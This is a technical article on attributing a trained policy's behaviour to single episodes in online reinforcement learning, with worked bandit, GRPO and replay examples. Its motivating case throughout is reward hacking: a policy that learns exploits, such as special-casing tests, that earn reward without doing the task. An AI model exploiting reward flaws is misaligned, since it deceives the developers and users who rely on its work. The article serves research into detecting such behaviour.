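# Defining the influence of a single episode in online reinforcement learning

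## How an episode shapes a policy that collects its own training data

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model acts, a scoring rule gives the result a numerical score, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model being trained is the *policy*, which gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. For a robot controller, the situation is a set of sensor readings and the action is a motor command. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is the text it produces. One complete attempt at a task is an *episode*, or rollout, and its score is its *reward*.

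In *online* reinforcement learning, the policy generates its training data during training. The current policy produces a batch of episodes, the algorithm updates the policy on that batch, and the updated policy produces the next batch. This loop repeats for as many rounds as the developer's budget allows. A run's *recorded history* is the full sequence of episodes it collected and learned from.

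Training data attribution traces a trained model's behaviour back to its training data. Researchers usually ask how the model would have turned out without a given piece of data. Safety researchers tend to ask this about a *disposition*, a tendency of the trained policy that they can measure as a probability or a score on test situations. One worrying disposition is favouring *exploits*, actions that earn reward through a flaw in the reward instead of by doing the task. For example, a coding model might special-case the tests and leave the bug in place. If training produces such a model, researchers will want to know which episodes caused the behaviour. In online reinforcement learning, this question is ambiguous because a run without a given episode would have gone on to collect different episodes, and researchers have to decide how to treat them.

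### From one episode to a changed policy

Let θ stand for the policy's weights and π(a | s) for the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s. An update has to turn a batch of episodes into a change in θ. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, write the most common estimate of the right direction as

g = average over the batch of [ ∇ log π(a | s) × A ]

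The factor ∇ log π(a | s) is the gradient of the log-probability, the direction in weight space that most quickly raises the probability of the action the policy took. The factor A is the *advantage*, an estimate of how much better that action turned out than the policy's usual result in the same situation. The algorithm moves θ a short distance along g, and the learning rate sets that distance. A positive advantage makes the action more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero has no effect. The simplest version of the method uses the raw reward in place of A. Subtracting a *baseline*, some typical reward, gives something closer to a true advantage and makes the update less noisy.

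Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in the same paper, makes several passes over each batch before collecting another. Repeated steps with the plain policy-gradient estimate often produced destructively large updates, so PPO removes the incentive to move the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one outside a band such as 0.8 to 1.2. Its advantage estimates are usually computed with a second, learned model that predicts future reward.

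Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), drops that second model but keeps PPO's clipped ratio. The policy generates a group of answers to one question, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Because each answer is compared only with others in its group, GRPO runs often use far more samples per prompt than PPO, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Shao and colleagues used 64 per question.

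Whichever algorithm a developer picks, the loop has the same two lines. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, set it out for PPO, and in slightly simplified notation it reads:

collect: D_t ~ P( · | θ_t)

update: θ_{t+1} = Update(θ_t, D_t)

Here D_t is the batch of episodes in round t, and P( · | θ_t) is the probability distribution over batches that the policy with weights θ_t would produce. Online training differs from related methods in that this distribution depends on the current weights, θ_t. Shao and colleagues compare several ways of fine-tuning a language model by where the data come from. Supervised fine-tuning learns from outputs that people selected. Rejection sampling fine-tuning learns from correct answers written by the starting model, which later updates don't change. PPO, GRPO and an online variant of rejection sampling fine-tuning all learn from the current policy's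 outputs.

### Leaving one example out of a fixed dataset

Take the collecting line away for a moment. A developer has a dataset D of labelled images, trains a model on it, and measures something about the result, say the probability f that the model reads a certain smudged digit as a 7. The *leave-one-out effect* of a training image z is

effect of z = f(model trained on D) − f(model trained on D without z)

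A positive effect means that z increased the measurement. Many papers subtract in the opposite order, which reverses the sign. For example, *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines the score as the measurement without z minus the measurement with z.

Researchers treat the effect of removing a training point and retraining as the quantity that methods needing less computation should reproduce. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) used a formula that estimates this effect from the finished model's gradients and curvature, without retraining. To test the formula, they removed points, retrained, and compared the actual changes with the predicted ones. The two matched closely for a logistic regression that classified handwritten digits. This test works only because researchers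 agree that retraining on the remaining data gives the right answer.

Neural networks complicate this a little because training starts from random weights and goes through the data in random order. Two runs on the same dataset therefore produce different models, and the difference between them can hide the effect of one example. The remedy is to pair the runs and average. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on attribution for large models, does this with GPT2-small, a small language model, and 1,024 fixed text sequences. For each of 50 random seeds, one model was trained on all the sequences and 50 models were each trained with a different sequence missing, for a total of 2,550 runs. Within a seed, every run used the same initial weights, data order and minibatches, so the missing sequence was the only planned difference. That is a lot of computing for 50 sequences and a small model, and Bae and colleagues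 call the procedure infeasible for large ones.

Even with fixed data, one must decide how to treat the randomness. But one doesn't have to decide what the other 1,023 sequences would have been, because they are stored in a file and removing one does not change the others. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) turns this into a small theorem. Suppose that after some round the distribution of later data no longer depends on the learner's state. After removing a data point, one can either give the altered learner the later data that the original learner saw or let the later data arrive afresh. Averaged over the possible futures, both procedures give the same effect. Supervised training on a file automatically meets the condition, which is why leave-one-out has one natural reading there.

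### Two routes from an episode to the final weights

When the policy collects its own training data, the condition in Rege's theorem fails. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a circular dependency in which earlier episodes drive the updates and the updated policy produces the next episodes. An episode can therefore affect the final weights directly, through the updates computed from it, and indirectly, by changing which episodes the policy collects later.

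One way an episode shapes the policy is through the *optimization channel*. The episode contributes a term to an update, which shifts the weights. Every later update then starts from different weights, so even the same later episode with the same reward has a different gradient. Later updates may shrink or enlarge the shift. This also happens in ordinary supervised training, and it would happen in an online run even if every later episode were held fixed.

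An episode also influences training through the *sampling channel*, which is absent in supervised training on a fixed dataset. The episode's update changes the policy's weights, and the changed policy collects different episodes. Suppose one successful exploit raises the probability of that exploit from one in a hundred to one in five. The next batch will contain about twenty times as many exploits as it otherwise would have, and each will earn reward and contribute its own update.

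Liu and colleagues call these the optimization effect and the sampling effect. They stress that the two are generally entangled, because new episodes cause new updates, which carry through later optimization and change the sampling again. They also point out that the sampling effect does not operate until the next collection. A PPO run that takes many steps on one batch therefore has long stretches in which only the optimization effect operates. In the GRPO run of Shao and colleagues, the policy received one update after each collection, so every step could affect the episodes collected next.

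Attribution methods built for fixed datasets account only for an episode's effect on the policy through optimization and omit its effect on the data the policy later collects. Hu and colleagues argued that scores which ignore this second effect would deviate significantly from the true influence, with errors that may compound exponentially over the training rounds. They also saw no direct way to trace gradients through data collection, because sampling an episode is not differentiable, and they limited their method to a single round of training. Liu and colleagues later got around this problem by differentiating the log-probability of the sampled data.

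Liu and colleagues also have evidence that an episode's effect in the round that uses it can be a poor guide to its overall effect. In LunarLander, where a simulated spacecraft has to land safely, they measured the influence of single recorded steps over increasing numbers of training rounds. Some steps that stabilized the lander looked harmful over a short horizon but turned out to be beneficial over a long one. Short-horizon scores also tended to overrate steps from late in an episode. These measurements do not show which channel caused the reversals, but they mean that an episode's effect has to be followed to the end of the run.

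### A two-round example

The smallest case with both channels has two rounds of training, because the sampling channel can only affect later rounds. Rege illustrates the problem with a two-step bandit, a task in which the learner repeatedly picks one of a few actions and gets a reward each time. The example here is similar, with simpler arithmetic.

A policy faces the same task in every episode and has two actions. The *honest* action is a real attempt at a task that is too hard for it, and earns reward 0. The *exploit* goes through a flaw in the checker and earns reward 1. The policy has a single weight x, and the probability of the exploit is

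p = sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Sigmoid turns any number into a probability: large negative x gives p near 0, x = 0 gives one half, and large positive x gives p near 1. Training starts at p = 0.10, which corresponds to x = ln(0.10 / 0.90) = −2.197. There are two rounds with one episode in each, and after each episode the update is

new x = x + 4 × reward × gradient of the log-probability of the chosen action

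This is the policy-gradient rule with the raw reward as the advantage, no baseline, and a learning rate of 4. The learning rate is very high so that two episodes can visibly change the policy as much as a great many would in a real run.

The log-probability of the exploit is log p, and its derivative with respect to x is 1 − p. For the honest action, the log-probability is log(1 − p) and the derivative is −p. An honest episode has reward 0, so its gradient is multiplied by zero and the policy doesn't change. An exploit always raises x, by 4 × (1 − p), so the step is large while the exploit is rare and shrinks as it becomes more common. If a positive baseline were subtracted from the reward, an honest episode would make the honest action less likely and the exploit more likely.

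In the recorded run, both episodes are exploits.

In round one the policy has probability p = 0.100 of using the exploit, and the exploit occurs. Its gradient is 1 − 0.100 = 0.900, so x rises by 4 × 1 × 0.900 = 3.600, from −2.197 to 1.403. This raises p to sigmoid(1.403) = 0.803.

In round two the policy takes the exploit again, which it now does with probability 0.803. The gradient is 1 − 0.803 = 0.197, so x rises by 4 × 1 × 0.197 = 0.789 (using unrounded figures), from 1.403 to 2.192. The final probability of taking the exploit is sigmoid(2.192) = 0.900.

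| Round | p before | Action | Reward | Gradient (1 − p) | Change in x | x after | p after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | exploit | 1 | 0.900 | +3.600 | 1.403 | 0.803 |
| 2 | 0.803 | exploit | 1 | 0.197 | +0.789 | 2.192 | 0.900 |

The policy exploited one time in ten at the start of training and nine times in ten by the end, so its final p is 0.900. How much of that 0.900 is due to the first episode?

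In the table, the first episode raised p by 0.703 and the second by 0.097, although both had the same action and the same reward. Crediting each episode with its increment would give the first about seven times as much credit only because it came first. The second increment was smaller because round one had left p little room to rise. Adding up the increments describes the order of events in one run, but does not compare that run with one that lacked the episode.

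A leave-one-out comparison also needs the final p of a run without the first episode, and both channels make that value hard to find. If the first update never happens, the policy enters round two at p = 0.10 instead of 0.803. An exploit in round two would then cause a much bigger step than the recorded one (the optimization channel), but there would probably be no exploit at all (the sampling channel).

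One option is to replay the recorded second episode on the unchanged policy anyway. Another is to let that policy act again in round two and average over what it might do. A third is to average over every way the whole run could have gone, including the first episode, since the recorded exploit had only a one-in-ten chance of happening. Each is a fair reading of "without the first episode", and they give very different numbers for this small run.

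## What it means to take one episode out

Replaying the recorded history, letting the policy act again and averaging over whole runs each specify what happens after round one, but not what happens in round one itself. The learner might collect the episode and learn nothing from it, process the batch as though the episode had never been there, or collect another episode in its place. These choices lead to different updates before any later data are collected. An earlier choice is whether to remove one attempt at a task or the task itself.

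### One attempt, or the prompt behind it

When developers fine-tune a language model with reinforcement learning, the dataset holds prompts, and the policy writes the answers during training. Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, trained models of one to eight billion parameters with PPO. In each round the model wrote eight answers to each of 64 prompts, for a batch of 512 episodes, and the run went through the prompt set five times. Each prompt therefore produced forty episodes, eight at each of five stages of training.

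An *occurrence* is one of those forty episodes, at a specific point in a specific run. The prompt is a data item that the same run or another run can reuse. Rege argues that attribution in this setting should attach to the occurrence, because the same content can have different effects when the learner is in a different state, as the two exploits in the two-round run did.

Someone who wants to know where a particular policy picked up an exploit needs to look at single occurrences of a prompt, because the prompt may be harmless and thirty-nine of its forty answers may have been honest. A developer cleaning the dataset for the next run can only act on prompts, because that run's episodes don't exist yet.

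An episode that occurs only once can still enter training several times. Shu and colleagues made two passes over each batch, so removing an episode from their training means removing it from both passes. In PPO, the episode also trains a second model, which predicts future reward. If the experimenter removes the episode only from the policy's loss, it can still alter the advantages of later episodes through this second model.

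### Four interventions

The experimenter can give the episode *zero weight*. Rege attaches a weight to each episode's contribution to the update, with 1 for an ordinary run and 0 for a learner that saw the episode but did not update on it. The episode stays in the prefix, the recorded history up to and including that episode, and Rege's model allows later data to depend on the prefix as well as on the policy's parameters. For example, a scheduler that picks the next prompt according to past successes still counts the episode, so zero weight removes only what the policy learned from it.

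*Deletion* removes the episode before the algorithm processes the batch, so the learner computes every average and baseline from the remaining episodes. *Replacement* swaps the episode for a fresh attempt at the same task, made by the policy with the weights it had at the time. The fresh attempt is random, so the effect is an average over the possible attempts. The experimenter can also keep the episode and *change its reward*, for example by giving an exploit the score that a sound checker would have given it.

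With a raw reward and one episode per round, giving an episode zero weight is the same as deleting it. The two differ in GRPO, because each answer's advantage depends on the rewards of the other answers in its group. For example, if a group has four answers to one prompt with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the first answer is an exploit, the mean reward is 0.25. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the advantages are 0.75 for the exploit and −0.25 for each of the others.

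Giving the exploit zero weight after this calculation leaves the other three answers with advantages of −0.25, so the update still makes each of them less likely. Removing the exploit before the calculation leaves three rewards of 0, so their mean is 0 and there is no update. The full GRPO formula also divides by the standard deviation, which is 0 for these three rewards, so the program has to treat 0/0 as 0, usually by adding a small constant to the denominator.

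The table gives the advantages under each intervention, for this group and for one with two successes.

| Intervention on the first answer | Rewards 1, 0, 0, 0 | Rewards 1, 1, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 | 0.50, 0.50, −0.50, −0.50 |
| Zero weight | no term, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 | no term, 0.50, −0.50, −0.50 |
| Deletion before centring | absent, 0, 0, 0 | absent, 0.67, −0.33, −0.33 |
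| Reward changed to 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −0.25, 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 |
| Replacement, fresh answer earns 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −0.25, 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 |
| Replacement, fresh answer earns 1 | 0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 | 0.50, 0.50, −0.50, −0.50 |

In the second group, changing the reward of one exploit raises the advantage of the other from 0.50 to 0.75. So if a developer catches only one of two exploits in a group and changes its reward, training reinforces the other more strongly.

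The three pushes of −0.25 that remain under zero weight come from the exploit's reward, since without it the group mean would be 0. In the two-action policy from the previous section, lowering the honest action's probability necessarily raises the exploit's. At p = 0.10, the exploit's own term adds 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.675 to the total push on x, and the three honest answers add 3 × 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.075, so zero weight removes nine-tenths of the push. At p = 0.50, it removes half. In GRPO, giving a single answer zero weight can therefore understate that answer's effect. Removing a whole prompt avoids this problem because it removes the group and its baseline together.

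In the two-round run, with later data resampled, giving the first episode zero weight has an effect of 0.710, since the expected final probability of the exploit is 0.880 with the update and 0.170 without it. Replacing the episode with a fresh attempt has an effect of 0.9 × 0.710 = 0.639. The fresh attempt has a one in ten chance of being another exploit, which would produce the same update and so no effect. Otherwise it would be honest, earn 0 and leave the model's parameters unchanged, as zero weight would.

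Replacement measures the effect of this attempt relative to what the policy would have done anyway, so the replacement effect shrinks as the behaviour becomes more common. If the policy already exploited nine times in ten, the replacement effect would be a tenth of the zero-weight effect. This ratio would not hold with a positive baseline, because a fresh honest attempt would no longer have the same effect as no attempt.

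Changing the exploit's reward to 0 also gives 0.710 here, because a reward of 0 cancels the update. Changing it to −1 gives 0.877, because the comparison run then learns to avoid the exploit, whose probability falls to 0.003 after round one. An experimenter who reports the effect of a reward change therefore has to state the new reward.

Published filters also have to choose one of these interventions. Shu and colleagues compute the advantages of all 512 episodes, score each episode, and then discard those with negative scores, which gives them zero weight. They also rescale the surviving episodes in proportion to their scores so that the average weight is 1, so discarding one episode changes the weights of the others. *Influence-based Online Experience Selection for Effective RLHF* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar filter with PPO, GRPO and REINFORCE++. Its records already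 have an advantage estimate before the filter runs. If the surviving GRPO answers keep those estimates, training will still lower the probability of the failures in a group whose only success was discarded.

These filters can improve training. Shu and colleagues report a statistically significant gain over their baselines in 36 of 45 settings, and their filter did better than discarding half the episodes at random. This is good evidence that the scores help identify which episodes to drop, but weaker evidence about any single score, because the filter drops many episodes at once and the experiments compare whole training runs.

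Dropping a harmful episode may also be the wrong correction. Hu and colleagues looked at the recorded steps that most harmed learning in FrozenLake, a small game in which an agent crosses a grid. They estimated each step's true advantage by playing on from it many times. For many of these steps, the advantage estimate used in training had the wrong sign, so the update made a bad move more likely or a good one less likely. Correcting the advantage of such a step is a different experiment from removing the step, and perhaps a more useful one.

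### Removing an episode and nudging its weight

Let F(w) be the measurement on the trained policy when the episode has weight w. The *finite* effect of giving the episode zero weight is F(1) − F(0). Most attribution methods avoid a second training run by estimating the *infinitesimal* effect, the slope F′(1), which describes how the measurement responds to a tiny change in the episode's weight. If F is a straight line, the slope equals the finite effect. Otherwise, the slope extrapolates from a tiny change in weight to full removal.

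Rege writes the weight as 1 + ε. Setting ε = −1 removes the episode's learning effect, and Rege takes the slope at ε = 0. Rege calculates finite effects by subtracting the recorded value from the perturbed one, so removing an episode that raised the exploit rate gives a negative finite effect, even though the slope is positive.

The effect of removing an episode can differ from the slope at w = 1. In round one of the example, the probability of the exploit after the update is sigmoid(−2.197 + 3.6w). Removing the episode sets w to 0 and lowers this probability from 0.803 to 0.100, an effect of 0.703. The slope at w = 1 is 3.6 × 0.803 × 0.197, about 0.570. After round two with resampled data, the slope is 0.263 and the effect of removal is 0.710.

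A larger learning rate makes this much worse. With a rate of 10 instead of 4, the first episode takes the policy to p = 0.999. The slope with respect to the episode's weight is then only 0.010, but removing the episode lowers the probability by 0.899. Ranking episodes by slope would put this one near the bottom, although it produced nearly all of the behaviour.

The finite effect and the slope can also have opposite signs. Suppose performance is 1 − (x − 1)², which is best at x = 1, and an episode moves x from 0 to 1.5. Performance is 0.75 with the episode and 0 without it, so the finite effect is +0.75. But the update overshot x = 1, so giving the episode slightly more weight would lower performance. The slope with respect to that weight is −1.5, which would wrongly suggest that the episode was harmful.

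Neither problem is likely within a single update of a large model. One episode among 512, at the learning rate of one in a million that Shu and colleagues used, moves the weights very little, and F is close to linear over such a short distance. Over many rounds, however, a tiny first step could lead to a large difference if the episode made an exploit just frequent enough for the policy to sample it again, and each new sample brought its own update.

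The most common estimate of the slope is the inner product of the gradient the episode contributes to the update and the gradient that would improve the target. A positive product means that the two point in broadly the same direction. *Dynamic Important Example Mining for Reinforcement Finetuning* (Tan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the finite effect of including one example in a single update, which is the total reward on a batch after updating on the whole batch, minus the total reward after updating on the batch without that example. Computing this exactly would take a separate update and evaluation for every example, so the paper instead uses the learning rate times the inner product of the example's gradient with the batch's gradient.

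The error has a proven bound, but the bound and the estimate both shrink in proportion to the learning rate, so a smaller learning rate alone does not guarantee that the estimate ranks examples correctly. The batch gradient also includes the example's own gradient. The dot product of a vector with itself is never negative, so this raises the estimate for examples with large gradients.

This difficulty arose before attribution was applied to reinforcement learning. Rege recounts two results from fixed datasets. Bae and colleagues (2022) found that practical influence-function calculations often approximate something other than the effect of leave-one-out retraining. Schioppa and colleagues (2023) analysed why interpreting influence functions as leave-one-out effects can fail for nonlinear models.

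*Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?* (Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues, 2024) estimates the influence of single steps without using a slope or retraining. The agents store steps in a *replay buffer* and learn from them repeatedly. Each stored step has its own random mask, which switches off about half of the network whenever the agent learns from that step. The other half, which the step did not train directly, serves as an estimate of the agent without the step. On a simulated humanoid robot, this took about a day, compared with an estimated 462 days for leave-one-out retraining.

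The method defines influence as the result without a piece of data minus the result with it. It was tested by checking the sign of each step's effect on the agent's fit to that step. The sign was right for more than 90% of steps for the value estimates and for more than 70% to 90% for the policy, depending on the robot. The test did not compare the size of the effects with actual retraining.

### Unit, later data and target

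Two attribution scores can disagree without either being wrong, because they may measure different things. Rege proposes three choices that a researcher has to state before a score has a definite meaning. The first is the *unit*, which is what the experimenter removes or reweights. The second is the *future semantics*, the rule for what happens to later data: the experimenter can freeze them, let the changed policy collect them again for a while or to the end, or substitute data from another policy. The third is the *target functional*, which is what the experimenter measures, such as the final policy's reward or its probability of taking a certain action. Making one of these choices does not determine the other two.

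*Understanding Data Influence in Reinforcement Finetuning* (Tan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines a training example's influence as how much the final training reward changes when the example is removed. It approximates this change by working back through the optimization, which again leads to an inner product, here with the average gradient of all the training samples. Rege notes that we still have to decide whether repeated uses of the same example count as one thing or several.

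Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance*, score prompts for the current policy using answers from the initial policy. They generate several answers to every prompt before training, reuse them throughout, and correct for the difference between the initial and current policies with probability ratios. Having the current policy answer each prompt several times would be the natural approach, but it is slow. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, one round of answers took about 320 seconds, while the gradient computation took 36.

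*Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 workshop paper, estimates an episode's influence across several training rounds while holding the recorded batches fixed. It reports that these estimates correlate strongly with the results of leave-one-out retraining that also holds the batches fixed.

| Work | Unit | Later data | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | One recorded step | None, since the score covers one round of updates | Probability of a chosen action, or a stand-in for expected return |
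| Shu and colleagues | One episode | None, since the score covers the current update | Fit to a set of answers that people preferred |
| Hiraoka and colleagues | One stored step, in every reuse | Frozen replay buffer | Return, or error in the value estimates |
| Tan and colleagues (2025) | One training example | Approximated from the optimization path | Final training reward |
| Tan and colleagues (2026) | One example in one batch | None, since the score covers one update | Total reward on the same batch |
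| Zhu and colleagues | One prompt | Answers from the initial policy stand in for new ones | Performance on validation prompts |
| *Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning* | One recorded step or episode | Frozen batches | A target built from a later, better policy's episodes |
| Rege | One occurrence | The changed policy collects all of it anew | Any measurement on the final policy |

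The choice of target matters when looking for exploits. An exploit earns reward, so a method whose target is training reward will tend to mark it as helpful. In the GRPO group with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, the exploit has the largest advantage, and its gradient will usually dominate the batch gradient that episodes are scored against. A method whose target doesn't depend on reward can mark the same exploit as harmful. Shu and colleagues score episodes against answers that people preferred. Among episodes that reached the correct final answer, those with negative scores more often used faulty or nonsensical reasoning. A language model labelled the reasoning, and its labels matched human labels on 93% of a sample of 100. Faulty reasoning isn't quite the same as an exploit, but both can earn undeserved reward.

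The rule for later data can also hide exploits. Zhu and colleagues rely on the trained policy staying close to the initial one, and they found that gradients from the old answers approximate those from new answers to a certain extent. But a probability ratio can only reweight stored answers. If none of the initial policy's stored answers contain the exploit, the score cannot reflect a prompt's part in teaching it, however often the current policy uses it.

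## Replaying the recorded history without the episode

The simplest way to handle later data is to leave them unchanged. The experimenter restores the policy's weights from just before the episode, leaves the episode out of its update, and trains on the rest of the recorded history in the original order. The policy doesn't act during this second run, because every later prompt, answer and reward comes from a file.

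### The replay operator

Rege calls this procedure the *replay operator* and writes it as a recursion. Let θ_t be the policy's weights at the start of round t, z_t the episode that the original run recorded in that round, and w_t the weight on what the policy learns from it. One round of training is then

θ_{t+1} = U_t(θ_t, z_t, w_t)

where U_t stands for whatever the training algorithm does with the episode. In the original run every w_t is 1. To replay the history without episode k, the experimenter sets w_k to 0, leaves the other weights at 1, and runs the same recursion over the same episodes z_1 to z_T. Call the policy's weights along this second path θ′. The two paths coincide up to the start of round k, so the experimenter can begin from a checkpoint saved there. After round k the policy's weights differ but the episodes don't.

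The *replay effect* of episode k on a measurement f is

replay effect = f(θ_{T+1}) − f(θ′_{T+1})

Rege subtracts the other way round here too.

An exact replay needs a record of the episodes, their rewards, the order of the minibatches, and the internal state of the optimizer. The optimizer's state matters because common optimizers such as Adam keep running averages of past gradients. A sensible first test is to replay the whole history with nothing removed. If the final weights don't match those of the original run, measured effects smaller than the mismatch can't be reliably attributed to removing the episode.

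*Experience replay* is a training technique in which an agent learns repeatedly from stored steps, as the agents of Hiraoka and colleagues did. *Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* (2026) applies it to language models, which need a lot of compute to generate fresh answers, and reports that a well-designed buffer can drastically reduce that compute without making the final model worse. Experience replay helps produce the original policy, whereas an experimenter uses the replay operator afterwards to work out what one episode contributed. The operator can also be applied to an agent that trained from a buffer, but Rege's formal model must then be extended so that the learner's state includes the buffer's contents and the random draws from it.

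### The example

Without the first exploit, x stays at −2.197 in round one of the two-round run, so the policy enters round two with p = 0.100. Replay then trains the policy on the recorded second episode. This changes x by the same amount as the first exploit did in the original run, so the final probability of the exploit is 0.803. The replay effect of the first episode is 0.900 − 0.803 = 0.097.

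This is a small number for an episode that took the policy from 0.100 to 0.803 in the original run. It is small because, with the first exploit removed, the second has a similar effect on the policy. Removing the second exploit instead also gives 0.097, for the same reason.

The replayed run is also an unlikely, though possible, history to compare with. A policy that had learned nothing in round one would still be at p = 0.100, so it would use the exploit in round two only one time in ten. In the original run, the first exploit had already raised that probability to 0.803. Replay removes the first exploit but keeps the second, which was probably a consequence of the first.

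The measured effect also depends on chance after the episode. If the recorded second action had been honest, the original run would have ended at 0.803 and the replay without the first episode at 0.100, for an effect of 0.703. The first episode and the policy it trained would be the same as in the recorded history, so the change in the effect would come only from the later draw.

One can also compute the slope of the replay effect by hand in the example. A tiny change in the first episode's weight shifts x after round one by 3.6 times that change. The replayed second episode then shrinks this shift, because another exploit raises x by less when x is already higher. The update adds 4 × (1 − p) to x, so it multiplies the shift by 1 − 4p(1 − p), which is 0.366 at p = 0.803. A small shift in the final x changes the final probability by 0.900 × 0.100, or about 0.090, per unit. Multiplying 3.6,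 0.366 and 0.090 gives a slope of 0.119, not far from the finite effect of 0.097.

In a neural network, the shrinking factor becomes a matrix, the identity minus the learning rate times the curvature of the loss, and each later update multiplies the shift by one such matrix. The optimization half of Liu and colleagues' estimator has this form. In directions where the loss has negative curvature, the matrix enlarges the shift.

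### Which probability goes into the update

The recursion does not specify what the recorded episode z_t includes. Training software usually stores each action with the probability the policy gave it when it was taken. PPO needs this probability because its objective multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the action's current probability to its logged one. The gradient of that ratio is the ratio times the gradient of the log-probability, so the ratio weights the update.

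In an ordinary run, the ratio is 1 at the first step of every round because the policy being updated is still the one that collected the batch. With one step per round, as in the example, PPO and the plain policy gradient therefore make the same updates, so nothing in the original run determines which convention a replay should follow.

The conventions give different results once an episode is removed. The replayed policy gives the second exploit a probability of 0.100, but the logged probability is 0.803. If the experimenter keeps the logged probability, the exploit gets a weight of 0.100 / 0.803 = 0.125. Then x rises by only 4 × 0.125 × 0.900, about 0.449, and the final probability is 0.148. If the experimenter recomputes the probability from the replayed policy, the weight is 1 and the earlier result does not change.

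| Run | Weight on the second exploit | Change in x in round two | Final p | Replay effect of the first episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | +0.789 | 0.900 | |
| Replay, probability recomputed | 1 | +3.600 | 0.803 | 0.097 |
| Replay, logged probability kept | 0.125 | +0.449 | 0.148 | 0.751 |

The same episode in the same recorded history has an effect of either 0.097 or 0.751, depending on which probability convention the replay uses. A slope would hardly reveal the difference, because the two conventions separate only as the policy moves away from the one that collected the data. With the logged probability, the shrinking factor becomes 0.522 and the slope is 0.170, compared with a slope of 0.119 with the recomputed probability.

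Learning from data that another policy collected is called *off-policy* learning, and PPO's ratio corrects for the difference on average by weighting each action by the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies. The policy that collected the second episode would exploit with probability 0.803, and each exploit would move the replayed x by 0.449, for an average move of 0.36. A policy at p = 0.100 that collected its own episode would exploit with probability 0.100 and move x by 3.600, which also averages 0.36. But a replay uses only the one recorded episode, which moves x by 0.449, while a policy at p = 0.100 collecting its own episode could only move x by 0 or 3.600.

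The choice between keeping the logged probability and recomputing it also affects whether replay leaves out the sampling channel, as it is meant to. A weight of 0.125 is small because the changed policy would rarely have sampled the exploit, so keeping the logged probability lets part of the sampling channel back in. Recomputing it keeps the channels separate, but treats a borrowed episode as though the policy had produced it. Recomputing is the better choice for someone who wants the optimization channel alone. Someone who reruns the original PPO code on the stored files will use the logged probability instead, perhaps without noticing.

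Published methods differ in how they handle the probability of a recorded action. In Rege's two-armed bandit, the record of a round holds only the action and the reward, and the update divides the reward by the current policy's probability of the action. A replay therefore recomputes the probability, and a less likely action gets a larger update. An exploit's reward would be multiplied by 10 at p = 0.100 and by 1.25 at p = 0.803. Liu and colleagues retrain policies on recorded batches after discarding some of the data. They call this retraining inherently off-policy, keep PPO's ratio, and add a penalty that limits how far the policy drifts from reference policies along the retraining path.

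Standard PPO's clipping is another problem for replay. Suppose the second action had been honest and had earned a positive advantage. Its logged probability would be 0.197, and the replayed policy would give it 0.900, for a ratio of about 4.6. With an upper limit such as 1.2, the clipped objective has no gradient at that ratio, so the replayed policy would learn nothing from the episode. Clipping was designed for policies that start each round at a ratio of 1, but a replayed policy can start far outside the clipping range. Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by using the version of PPO that replaces clipping with a penalty for moving away from the old policy.

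With language models, the two probabilities can differ even when no episode has been removed. The documentation of verl, a library for training language models with reinforcement learning, lists ways the data can come from a different distribution than the one being trained, including generating answers with different numerical precision, different software, or weights that are a few updates old. A replay that recomputes every probability may therefore fail to reproduce even the unaltered run.

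A replay can also use either recorded or recomputed advantages. Suppose the example subtracted a baseline equal to the policy's expected reward, which here is p. The original run would then end at p = 0.788, and the second exploit would have an advantage of 0.261, because by then the policy usually exploited. Replaying with that recorded advantage and recomputed probabilities ends at p = 0.221, an effect of 0.567. Recomputing the advantage for a policy at p = 0.100 gives 0.900, because that policy would rarely exploit, and the effect falls to 0.049. GRPO calculates advantages from the rewards within a group, so its replay keeps the recorded ones automatically. In PPO, the advantages depend on whether the experimenter also replays the training of the model that predicts rewards.

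### Replay as a direct effect

In statistics, a direct effect leaves out influence that passes through an intermediate variable, called a *mediator*. Suppose a drug causes headaches, patients with headaches take aspirin, and aspirin also affects the disease. The drug then affects the disease both directly and through the aspirin, which is the mediator. Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) defines the *natural direct effect* as the change in the outcome when the treatment changes but the mediator keeps the value it would have had without the change.

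In online training, the treatment is learning from the episode and the later data are the mediator. Let Y(w, D) be the final measurement when the episode has weight w and the policy then trains on later data D. Let D(1) be the data that the policy collects after learning from the episode, and D(0) the data that it collects after skipping it. Then

replay effect = Y(1, D(1)) − Y(0, D(1))

If the change in treatment is removing the episode, the original run is the starting point and the later data stay at D(1). The replay effect is then Pearl's natural direct effect with the sign reversed, because Pearl subtracts the starting point from the changed case. This reading fits recomputed probabilities better than logged ones because, as explained above, a logged probability lets the mediator's dependence on the treatment affect the result through the weights.

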